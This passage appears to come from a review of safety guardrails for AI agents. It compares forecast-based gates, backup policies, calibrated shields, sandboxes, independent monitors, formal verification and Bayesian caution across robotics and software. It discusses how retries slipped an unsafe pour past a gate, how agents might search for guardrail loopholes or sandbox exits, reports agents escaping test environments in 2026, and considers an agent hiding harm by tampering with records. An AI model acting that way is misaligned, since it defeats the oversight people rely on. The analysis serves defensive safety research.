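A gate could make an agent safer just by interrupting it, even if the gate's forecasts were poor. Zhao and colleagues tested this on the digital workflows by corrupting the forecasts. In four versions, they kept the predictor's judgement of whether each action was risky but removed the explanation, garbled it, or replaced it with unrelated text or filler. In a fifth, they reversed the judgement, so the gate blocked actions the predictor had rated safe and allowed those it had rated risky. They also tested a system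 that, instead of forecasting the result of a proposed action, carried it out in a separate copy of the environment and checked what happened. The table shows some of the results for Qwen.

| Feedback | Safety adherence | Task completion |
|---|---|---|
| No forecast | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Normal gate | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Unrelated explanation | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Reversed judgement | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| Result of a real test | 84.7 | 78.3 |

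The reversed gate scored highest on safety because it blocked harmless actions, which are most of what the agent proposes, and an agent that does almost nothing breaks few rules. With Gemini, the reversed gate had a perfect safety score but a completion score of only 4.7. A safety score therefore means little without the completion score. Inactivity probably doesn't explain the normal gate's result, since Qwen gained 8.3 points on safety with it and lost only 1.2 points on completion.

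When the gate gave Qwen unrelated explanations, the safety gain survived even though the agent never learned what was wrong with its action, but completion fell by more than 10 points. For Qwen, the protection therefore seems to come from stopping the action and forcing another attempt, while the explanation mainly helps the agent find an acceptable way to finish. GLM showed a similar pattern, but Gemini's safety and completion both fell without a useful explanation.

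The spoiled versions kept the judgement that controls the gate, so we can't conclude that the forecast itself is irrelevant. A better test of that judgement would be to compare it with a gate that blocks the same number of actions at random. If the random gate raised safety as much, the gain would come from the interruptions alone.

The experiments in *JANUS* are the strongest evidence that forecasts matter. When Xiong and colleagues stopped their guardrail from writing a forecast before its judgement, the average rate of unsafe outcomes rose from 7.2 to 12.3 per cent. The rate was 14.9 per cent for a version that had never learned to forecast. When they supplied a true summary of what happened next, the rate fell to 5.2 per cent.

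The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Xiong and colleagues changed the information used to make the judgement, while Zhao and colleagues mostly changed what the agent was told afterwards. Together, they suggest that a good forecast improves a guardrail's decisions about what to block, and that the forecast's wording matters less for safety once the decision is made.

How well a guardrail uses its forecasts also depends on its training. Xiong and colleagues rewarded forecasts partly for matching the real outcome and partly for leading to a correct judgement. When they rewarded only the match, unsafe outcomes doubled to 14.5 per cent. When they trained forecasting and judging separately, the rate rose to 25.4 per cent. A reasonable forecast can thus still lead to a wrong judgement, but joint training reduces the problem.

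Agents can also fail to make good use of a guardrail's forecasts. In Zhao and colleagues' advice setting, agents asked for a forecast in 25 to 47 per cent of the digital workflows. After receiving one, they changed their next action about nine times in ten, but the recorded rate of correcting an unsafe action to a safe one was between 0 and 20 per cent. In their recorded reasoning, agents treated a forecast of zero risk as confirmation of their existing plans. In one such case, the agent filed a compliance report without further checks, and the benchmark recorded an access violation.

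The results are less clear for the three agents whose proposed actions were actually tested. All three still committed violations, which Zhao and colleagues take as a sign that agents don't carry correct information into later decisions. But each test covered only one action, so it could have missed harm that builds up over several. Accurate feedback also raised Gemini's safety adherence from 72.2 with the normal gate to 82.4, with no loss of completion.

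### How this compares with robots

Two of the failures also occur in robotics. Predictions became less reliable further into the future, and good average accuracy masked missed hazards. Both appeared in models with far broader training than any robot's, which suggests that broad data alone will not remove them.

A robot's safety filter has no real equivalent of failing to act on a correct forecast, because it switches to the backup policy automatically and nothing downstream can misread the warning. A planner with a guardrail cost would have the same advantage, since the predicted cost directly determines which plan it picks. On this point, LeCun's design looks better than a guardrail that gives a language model written advice. The problem would return if the plan then went to a language model that was free to reinterpret it.

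The predictors also differ from the world models in LeCun's proposal. Most of the predictors write their forecasts in words, and a trained model judges the result instead of a fixed cost function. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) is one exception. Its guardrail compresses an agent's history into a latent state, predicts the next one and uses it to score both immediate danger and danger that is building up. The researchers trained the latent state on labelled hazards so that it would keep the evidence of risk. A check takes 25 milliseconds, and in live tests the guardrail reached a safety rate of 73 per cent while preserving 90 per cent of task utility. A latent world model can therefore work for software agents as well as robots. However, DreamGuard's thresholds come from conformal calibration on safe runs, so they limit only false alarms, as UNISafe's do.

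In tests by Zhao and colleagues, the gate raised Qwen's safety adherence by 8.3 points when Qwen made its own forecasts, 2.7 points when Gemini made them, and 3.7 points when DeepSeek-V4-Flash did. A different predictor therefore did not help Qwen, although using one model as both agent and predictor might give the two the same blind spots.

The most important difference is that none of these agents searches for actions that its guardrail will allow. Each proposes an action and revises it only after the guardrail refuses it. The miss rates here could therefore underestimate the rate for an agent that plans ways to get past its guardrail.

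Even a few retries can get an unsafe action past the gate. In one household run, the agent was asked to pour water into a mug next to a live power strip. The gate blocked the action, and the predictor recommended switching off the strip. The agent tried, but the simulator did not allow it, so the agent proposed pouring again. The predictor's assessment mentioned that the strip was still live, but this time it put the risk at 0.45, below the threshold of 0.7. The gate let the action through, and the run failed its safety check.

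## Which robotic remedies have a counterpart in open-ended environments?

The gate in the household run had no backup policy, although not pouring would have been safe. Backup policies work for robots because robots usually have a safe action available. The other robotic remedies also depend on conditions that laboratories provide but a general agent may lack.

### Somewhere safe to stop

A backup policy is useful only in states where it can still prevent failure. Mootz and colleagues define this recoverable set as the states from which following the backup policy avoids failure for a fixed number of steps and ends in a safe region that the policy never leaves.

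For example, a spacecraft in safe mode turns its solar panels towards the Sun and contacts ground control, as *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026) describes. Suppose the turn takes ten minutes, and the safe region consists of the states in which the panels face the Sun and the battery is charging. A craft with 30 minutes of battery left is in the recoverable set, but one with eight minutes left is outside it, even though everything on board still works, because its battery will run out during the turn.

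The filter allows an action only if it leads to a state in the recoverable set, and otherwise takes the backup action. A system that starts in the set then never leaves it. The proof is short:

1. Take any state in the set. The backup policy leads from there through a series of safe states, x₁, x₂, … xₕ, and xₕ lies in the safe region.
2. Take one backup step, to x₁. From there, the policy passes through the same states x₂ to xₕ and then reaches one new state.
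3. The new state also lies in the safe region, because the policy never leaves that region.
4. So x₁ meets both requirements and belongs to the recoverable set.

After one minute of turning, the spacecraft needs nine more minutes and has 29 minutes of battery, so it is still safe.

The proof assumes that an action in a given state always has the same result and that the filter can tell which states are in the set. In the maze experiment, the backup policy was to brake for ten actions. In all 2,500 runs that Mootz and colleagues checked, the ball stopped and touched nothing afterwards.

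A ball at rest stays safe indefinitely, but many tasks outside robotics have no comparable state in which to stop. Suppose an agent has taken £500 out of one account and has not yet paid it into another. If it stops there, the money is missing. Database transactions prevent this by either completing every step or undoing them all, so the agent has an excellent backup policy within a single database. But once the money has reached another bank and the recipient has spent it, the agent may have no way to get it back.

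An agent that controls a patient's insulin drip has a harder problem. Stopping the insulin is dangerous, and so is continuing at the same rate, because the patient's needs change. But if a nurse can always arrive within ten minutes, designers can define the recoverable set as the states in which the patient will stay safe for ten minutes at a fixed rate. The agent then has to call the nurse before the patient's state leaves that set. A spacecraft in safe mode relies on people in much the same way, since it waits for instructions from the ground.

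Even a robot can do harm by stopping. In *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026) imagine a household robot carrying a hot pan when a child walks towards its path. A fixed rule against hot objects near children would make the robot freeze, still holding the pan. They suggest it should instead slow down, keep a metre away from the child rather than the usual 30 centimetres, and put the pan down farther away.

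Safe mode also effectively halts the mission. Hobbs and colleagues therefore describe an alternative, the reversionary backup, which hands control to a simpler, more trusted controller that can finish the job. A company could do the same by passing a doubtful payment to its ordinary accounting software. But this only works if a simpler method exists, and people want general agents partly for tasks that have none. The researchers flew a neural controller on a small satellite but left reporting on its guardrails' performance to a later paper, so the flight doesn't show how well such backups work.

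A general agent can therefore have a backup policy wherever it can undo its actions or hand over control in time. Designers can make this possible in more situations by keeping actions reversible for longer, for example by holding each payment for a day before sending it.

### Enough similar cases

The parking experiments in *JEPA-Shield* show what calibration can add to a planner. A simulated car, or a tractor with a trailer, has to reach a parking space using overhead images. The planner adds a margin for error to its predictions as follows:

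1. Take 1,000 recorded manoeuvres that the model has not trained on, and find the largest prediction error in each. Errors count relative to the largest training error at the same distance into the future.
2. Use the 951st smallest of these values to set the margin, which should then cover 95 per cent of new manoeuvres.
3. Check the first step of a plan followed by braking, then the first two steps followed by braking, and so on. Keep the longest version that stays safe everywhere within the margin.
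4. Apply this check to every candidate and again to the final plan.

The last check is needed because the planner averages its candidate plans. If one safe plan passes a post on the left and another passes it on the right, their average may hit the post.

The table gives results for 96 runs in each of three settings: the car, the tractor with a trailer, and a car in a photorealistic car park.

| Planner | Successful runs (%) | Unsafe runs (%) |
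|---|---|---|
| Safety penalty in the objective | 29.2 / 35.4 / 57.3 | 36.5 / 41.7 / 12.5 |
| JEPA-Shield without the shield | 75.0 / 60.4 / 84.4 | 34.4 with the trailer |
| JEPA-Shield without the error margin | 78.1 / 72.9 / 97.9 | Some in the first two settings |
| Full JEPA-Shield | 84.4 / 82.3 / 99.0 | 0 / 0 / 0 |

The planner in the top row closely resembles a heavily weighted guardrail cost. A learned predictor estimates the clearance from obstacles, and any candidate with a predicted collision receives a large penalty. This planner still had 87 unsafe runs out of 288. The penalty is only part of the explanation, because this planner predicted clearance directly from latent states, whereas the others predicted the vehicle's motion. The shield's own effect is clearest with the trailer, where adding the shield to the same planner cut unsafe runs from 34.4 per cent to none.

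The theory behind the shield promises that a plan will meet the constraints with at least 95 per cent probability, under five assumptions:

- The new case is exchangeable with the calibration cases.
- The vehicle has a valid backup plan at the start.
- The constraint checks err on the side of caution. Calibration covers errors in the predicted motion but not in the map of obstacles.
- The obstacles stay where they are.
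- The vehicle carries out the whole plan without replanning.

The experiments departed from the last assumption because the vehicle replanned every 0.2 seconds. One manoeuvre with the trailer took 25.4 seconds, or 127 plans. If each plan has up to a 5 per cent chance of failing, adding those chances together gives no useful limit for the whole manoeuvre. Limiting the manoeuvre's chance of failure to 5 per cent would require a limit of about 0.04 per cent per plan and at least 2,539 calibration cases. A simulator can easily supply that many, but the absence of failures in these runs is an experimental result that goes well beyond what the theorem guarantees.

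Exchangeability is a more serious difficulty. The calibration manoeuvres followed recorded actions, but in use the planner picks the actions and may favour plans that exploit the model's errors. The guarantee holds for the chosen plan only if that plan resembles the calibration cases, because it does not cover all the candidate plans at once. Mootz and colleagues calibrated their guarantee on random actions, so it has the same gap, and they leave extending it to planned actions for future work.

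A general agent can meet the condition when its work recurs and has measured results. An agent that schedules deliveries could compare 1,000 predicted arrival times with the actual ones and leave a suitable margin for error, but an agent that negotiates a company merger has no such collection of similar cases.

Broad training doesn't automatically make new cases similar to old ones. In the parking experiments, the researchers fine-tuned an NVIDIA robot model with 3 billion parameters for the task. It parked the car in every replay of a training run but in only 15.6 per cent of new scenarios, and 77.1 per cent of the new runs were unsafe. A larger model might do better, but designers would still have to test it on the new cases.

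### Limits on where the agent can act

Engineers can also keep a machine away from unfamiliar situations. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) describes a self-driving car that has to meet its full safety specification only in stated conditions, such as certain kinds of traffic and weather. Monitors track those conditions and trigger a backup action if the car is about to leave them. Outside those conditions, the car has to follow a smaller set of core rules.

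For a software agent, the counterparts are limited permissions and sandboxes (isolated computing environments). Such limits can also improve the reliability of a guardrail cost. If an agent can order only from a list of 200 drugs, errors in its world model about any other drug cannot lead to a harmful order.

This protection requires every effect on the outside world to pass through the boundary. *Containment Verification* (2026) offers a formal guarantee for agent software under that condition. The guarantee holds whatever the agent is trying to do, and it doesn't depend on predicting how the outside world will respond, which is a great advantage over a guardrail cost. But it covers only rules about the agent's actions and the state of the system, such as a ban on sending certain files, so an agent with permission to write to customers can still mislead them.

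LeCun blames badly built sandboxes for the 2026 incidents in which AI agents got out of their test environments, and has called them "totally preventable" (Constantin, 2026, *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*). He may well be right that better engineering would have kept the agents in. The agents also had no guardrail costs of the kind he proposes, so the incidents are not evidence against his design.

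But his answer relies on a boundary around the agent instead of a cost inside it, and search can defeat a boundary too. Unlike a robot arm bolted to a table behind a safety fence, a software agent can try thousands of ways out of its sandbox and needs only one to work. A small, formally verified interface greatly reduces this danger by making the environment less open-ended, though each permission that makes the agent more useful also gives it more ways to do harm.

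### A monitor that makes different mistakes

A second check helps most when it fails for different reasons from the system it checks. Suppose an agent proposes a harmful action in one task out of 100, and a monitor misses one harmful action in 100. If their errors are independent, a harmful action gets past the monitor in one task out of 10,000.

If a tenth of the agent's harmful proposals come from a false belief that the monitor shares, the monitor misses all of those. Its overall miss rate becomes 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 10.9 per cent, and harm gets through in about one task out of 900. Cutting the monitor's miss rate on the remaining cases from 1 to 0.1 per cent lowers the overall rate only to 10.1 per cent, because the monitor still misses every harmful proposal that comes from the shared belief.

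Kim, Chen and colleagues therefore recommend that a monitor share no parameters or training objectives with the model it checks, and as little training data as possible. They warn that this is difficult when the monitor is itself a large pretrained model, because even models from different companies may share training data, design choices and test procedures, and so make the same mistakes. Their position paper calls for ways to measure this overlap but doesn't measure it.

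Their proposed architecture has two gates. A decision gate checks whether a plan is appropriate, and an action gate keeps the motor commands within physical limits. The action gate can use geometry and force measurements, which do not depend on the model's training data. The separate safety encoder in the maze experiment was less independent, because it used the same camera images as the planner's encoder.

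For a general agent, bank records, spending limits and software tests can serve as the action gate. Judging whether advice is misleading requires something more like the decision gate, and the obvious candidate is another language model trained on much the same text. A human expert is more independent but slower, and may rely on the agent's own account of what it did.

A monitor can be useful even if it isn't independent of the controller. On the satellite, Hobbs and colleagues tested a watchdog that predicts a neural controller's performance from its internal activations. The predicted performance began to fall after about 900 seconds, almost six minutes before the satellite stopped meeting its pointing requirement at about 1,250 seconds. This was a single case, however, and the satellite was correctly turning its sensor away from the Sun. Such a watchdog can detect signs of trouble that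 appeared in its training simulations, but it may fail along with the controller if both were trained on the same inaccurate simulation.

### A model with a known limit on its error

Dalrymple and colleagues propose giving AI systems a quantitative guarantee of safety using three parts: a world model, a safety specification that defines acceptable effects, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification according to the model. LeCun's design has counterparts to the first two, a learned world model and a guardrail cost. Its planner searches for a plan with a low predicted cost but does not prove that the plan is safe.

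The case for proofs draws on the history of bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and better theory later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4 per cent per decade. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone cannot give comparable confidence in a powerful AI system, because the system may meet situations the tests did not include.

A proof about a model tells us about the real world only if we know how wrong the model can be. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan of n steps that is safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least

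(1 − ε)ⁿ

For a plan of 1,000 steps to be safe with 99.9 per cent probability, ε has to be about one in a million. Confirming that by testing would take roughly three million error-free steps in conditions like those the agent will face. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from 0 to 5 by how much safety they could provide. A trained black-box simulator, which LeCun's agents would use, is at level 1. Level 3 requires causal models that human experts have fully audited, and level 4 requires models with a proven link to the laws of physics.

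They give three replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model this well. First, a model can include its own uncertainty, so the guarantee is weaker where the model is less reliable. Second, an AI system that can reliably carry out dangerous plans must have an accurate model, so accurate models must be possible. Third, every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

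The last reply is good, but the argument from dangerous plans proves less than it seems to. A plan can succeed if the model is accurate about the path the plan takes, even if the model misses harmful side effects that don't affect whether the plan works. A guarantee requires the model to be accurate about every harmful side effect.

People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing a range of possible human behaviours and proving that the system is safe under all of them. This works well for a car that has to allow for a pedestrian stepping in any direction, but badly for an agent that sends emails, because almost any email could conceivably lead some reader to do something harmful. The verifier would reject nearly every email unless the designers ruled out some responses, and they might rule out responses that real readers would have.

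### Caution across several theories

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, start from the fact that nobody knows which model of the world is correct. Their system would consider many theories, rate how plausible each one is given the data, and reject an action if a sufficiently plausible theory predicts harm. Suppose three theories remain:

| Theory | Plausibility | Predicted chance of harm | Product |
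|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 1% | 0.007 |
| B | 25% | 8% | 0.020 |
| C | 5% | 90% | 0.045 |

The average chance of harm, weighted by plausibility, is 7.2 per cent, so a guardrail with a limit of 10 per cent would allow the action. The cautious rule instead uses the prediction of the theory with the highest product of plausibility and chance of harm. That prediction is 90 per cent, so the rule rejects the action. Bengio and colleagues prove that, after enough independent observations, this prediction is never lower than the true chance of harm, but they do not calculate how many observations are enough.

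An agent's observations are not independent, because its earlier actions affect what it observes later. For this case, the researchers rank the theories from most to least plausible. They keep a theory if its plausibility is at least a fraction α of the total plausibility of that theory and all those ranked above it. They then use the highest chance of harm under any theory they kept. The rule drops theory C and allows the action when α = 0.1, but keeps C and rejects the action when α = 0.04.

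The highest prediction is then at least as high as the true chance of harm at every step, with probability 1 − δ, provided that

α < δ × (initial plausibility of the true theory)

If the true theory started with a plausibility of one in 1,000 and δ is 5 per cent, α has to be below 0.00005. The system must then account for very implausible theories, and some of them will probably predict harm from harmless actions.

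The researchers tested this trade-off in a simulated game where an agent repeatedly chose among ten options with unknown rewards. A reward above a certain limit caused an explosion that ended the game. The guardrail rejected almost every action when α was close to 0, and explosions were frequent when α was close to 1. At values in between, the cautious rule did about as well as the plain average, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The game had only 1,024 possible theories, so the agent could compare all of them, which a general agent could not do.

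The method offers a partial answer to an agent that hides harm, for example by making it difficult for customers to complain. Suppose one theory defines harm as actual harm and another defines it as recorded harm. Both predict the same data as long as the records are accurate, so the data cannot show which is right. A sufficiently cautious system keeps both theories. If the first also counts tampering with the records as harmful, the system can avoid tampering even though it has never seen an example of it.

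All of this requires the true theory to be among the candidates. If no candidate includes an unknown drug interaction, that interaction gets no plausibility, however cautious the rule is. Bengio and colleagues list other open problems, including excessive caution, the difficulty of calculating plausibility for large theories, and how to stop an agent from finding loopholes in the learned risk estimate. The last of these is the model exploitation problem.

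### The critics and the state of the work in 2026

The main criticism of these proposals concerns the world model. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete sets of symbolic rules. Even with such rules, a verifier would need more accurate data about starting conditions than anyone is likely to have. *Formal Verification is Overrated* similarly points out that scientists do not yet know what much of the RNA in the human body does. It supports using AI to write verified software but denies that this can replace other work on AI safety.

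These objections are strong against a medical adviser, one of Dalrymple and colleagues' examples, because it would need a model of human physiology. They are much weaker against another example, translating a program from one language to another, because both programs have exact definitions.

*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) identifies a limit on verification that applies even with unlimited computing power. Any sound verifier can describe only a finite amount of information, so some cases are too complex for it to certify. This rules out a verifier that can approve every safe system, but it doesn't stop designers from building systems simple enough to verify.

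Progress has been faster on the tools than on models of the world. ARIA, a British public research agency, funds the Safeguarded AI programme to develop this approach, and Dalrymple led it at first. In November 2025, the agency dropped its plan to fund a dedicated machine-learning team. ARIA (2025) explained that it expected general progress in AI to supply many of the necessary capabilities anyway. The programme now concentrates on its software tools, and ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists cybersecurity and microelectronics as the likely first applications.

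The method suits both fields because people designed the systems and can describe them exactly. Better AI can write longer proofs about such systems, but greater length doesn't make a proof more reliable if it is based on a wrong model of a patient.

### How far a general agent can meet each condition

Three remedies from the earlier experiments also belong in this comparison: UNISafe avoids uncertain predictions, Cao and Bansal's method uses feedback from past errors, and the round-trip check compares a plan's predicted states with its actions. An open-ended setting does not fully meet any of the conditions in the table, although many individual tasks within it come close.

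| Remedy | Condition | Met in an open-ended setting? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup policy | A known action leads from every permitted state to lasting safety | In part | Agents can undo many software actions or hand over to a person, but some effects are permanent and some tasks are dangerous to interrupt |
| Calibrated shield | New plans resemble the calibration cases | In part | Recurring tasks with measured results can supply such cases, but new kinds of task cannot |
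| Restricted operating domain | Every effect passes through the boundary, and the permitted effects are harmless | In part | Designers can secure a narrow interface, but useful permissions also allow some harm |
| Independent monitor | The monitor's errors differ from the agent's | In part | Fixed rules and exact records are independent, but models that judge advice share training data |
| Formal guarantee | The world model's error has a known limit | Not at all | Nobody can set such a limit for people, markets and bodies, though engineers can for some chips and programs |
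| Cautious choice among theories | The true theory is among the candidates | Not at all | No workable collection covers everything a general agent may meet |
| Avoidance of uncertainty | Wrong predictions look uncertain, and the agent can do its job without unfamiliar actions | In part | Broad training makes more situations familiar, but new tasks are part of the job and some errors look certain |
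| Error feedback | Prediction errors become visible before they do harm | In part | Many software results appear within seconds, but other outcomes take weeks or never appear |
| Round-trip check | The predicted states reveal which action led to them | In part | A new calendar entry reveals the request behind it, but other actions leave no visible trace |
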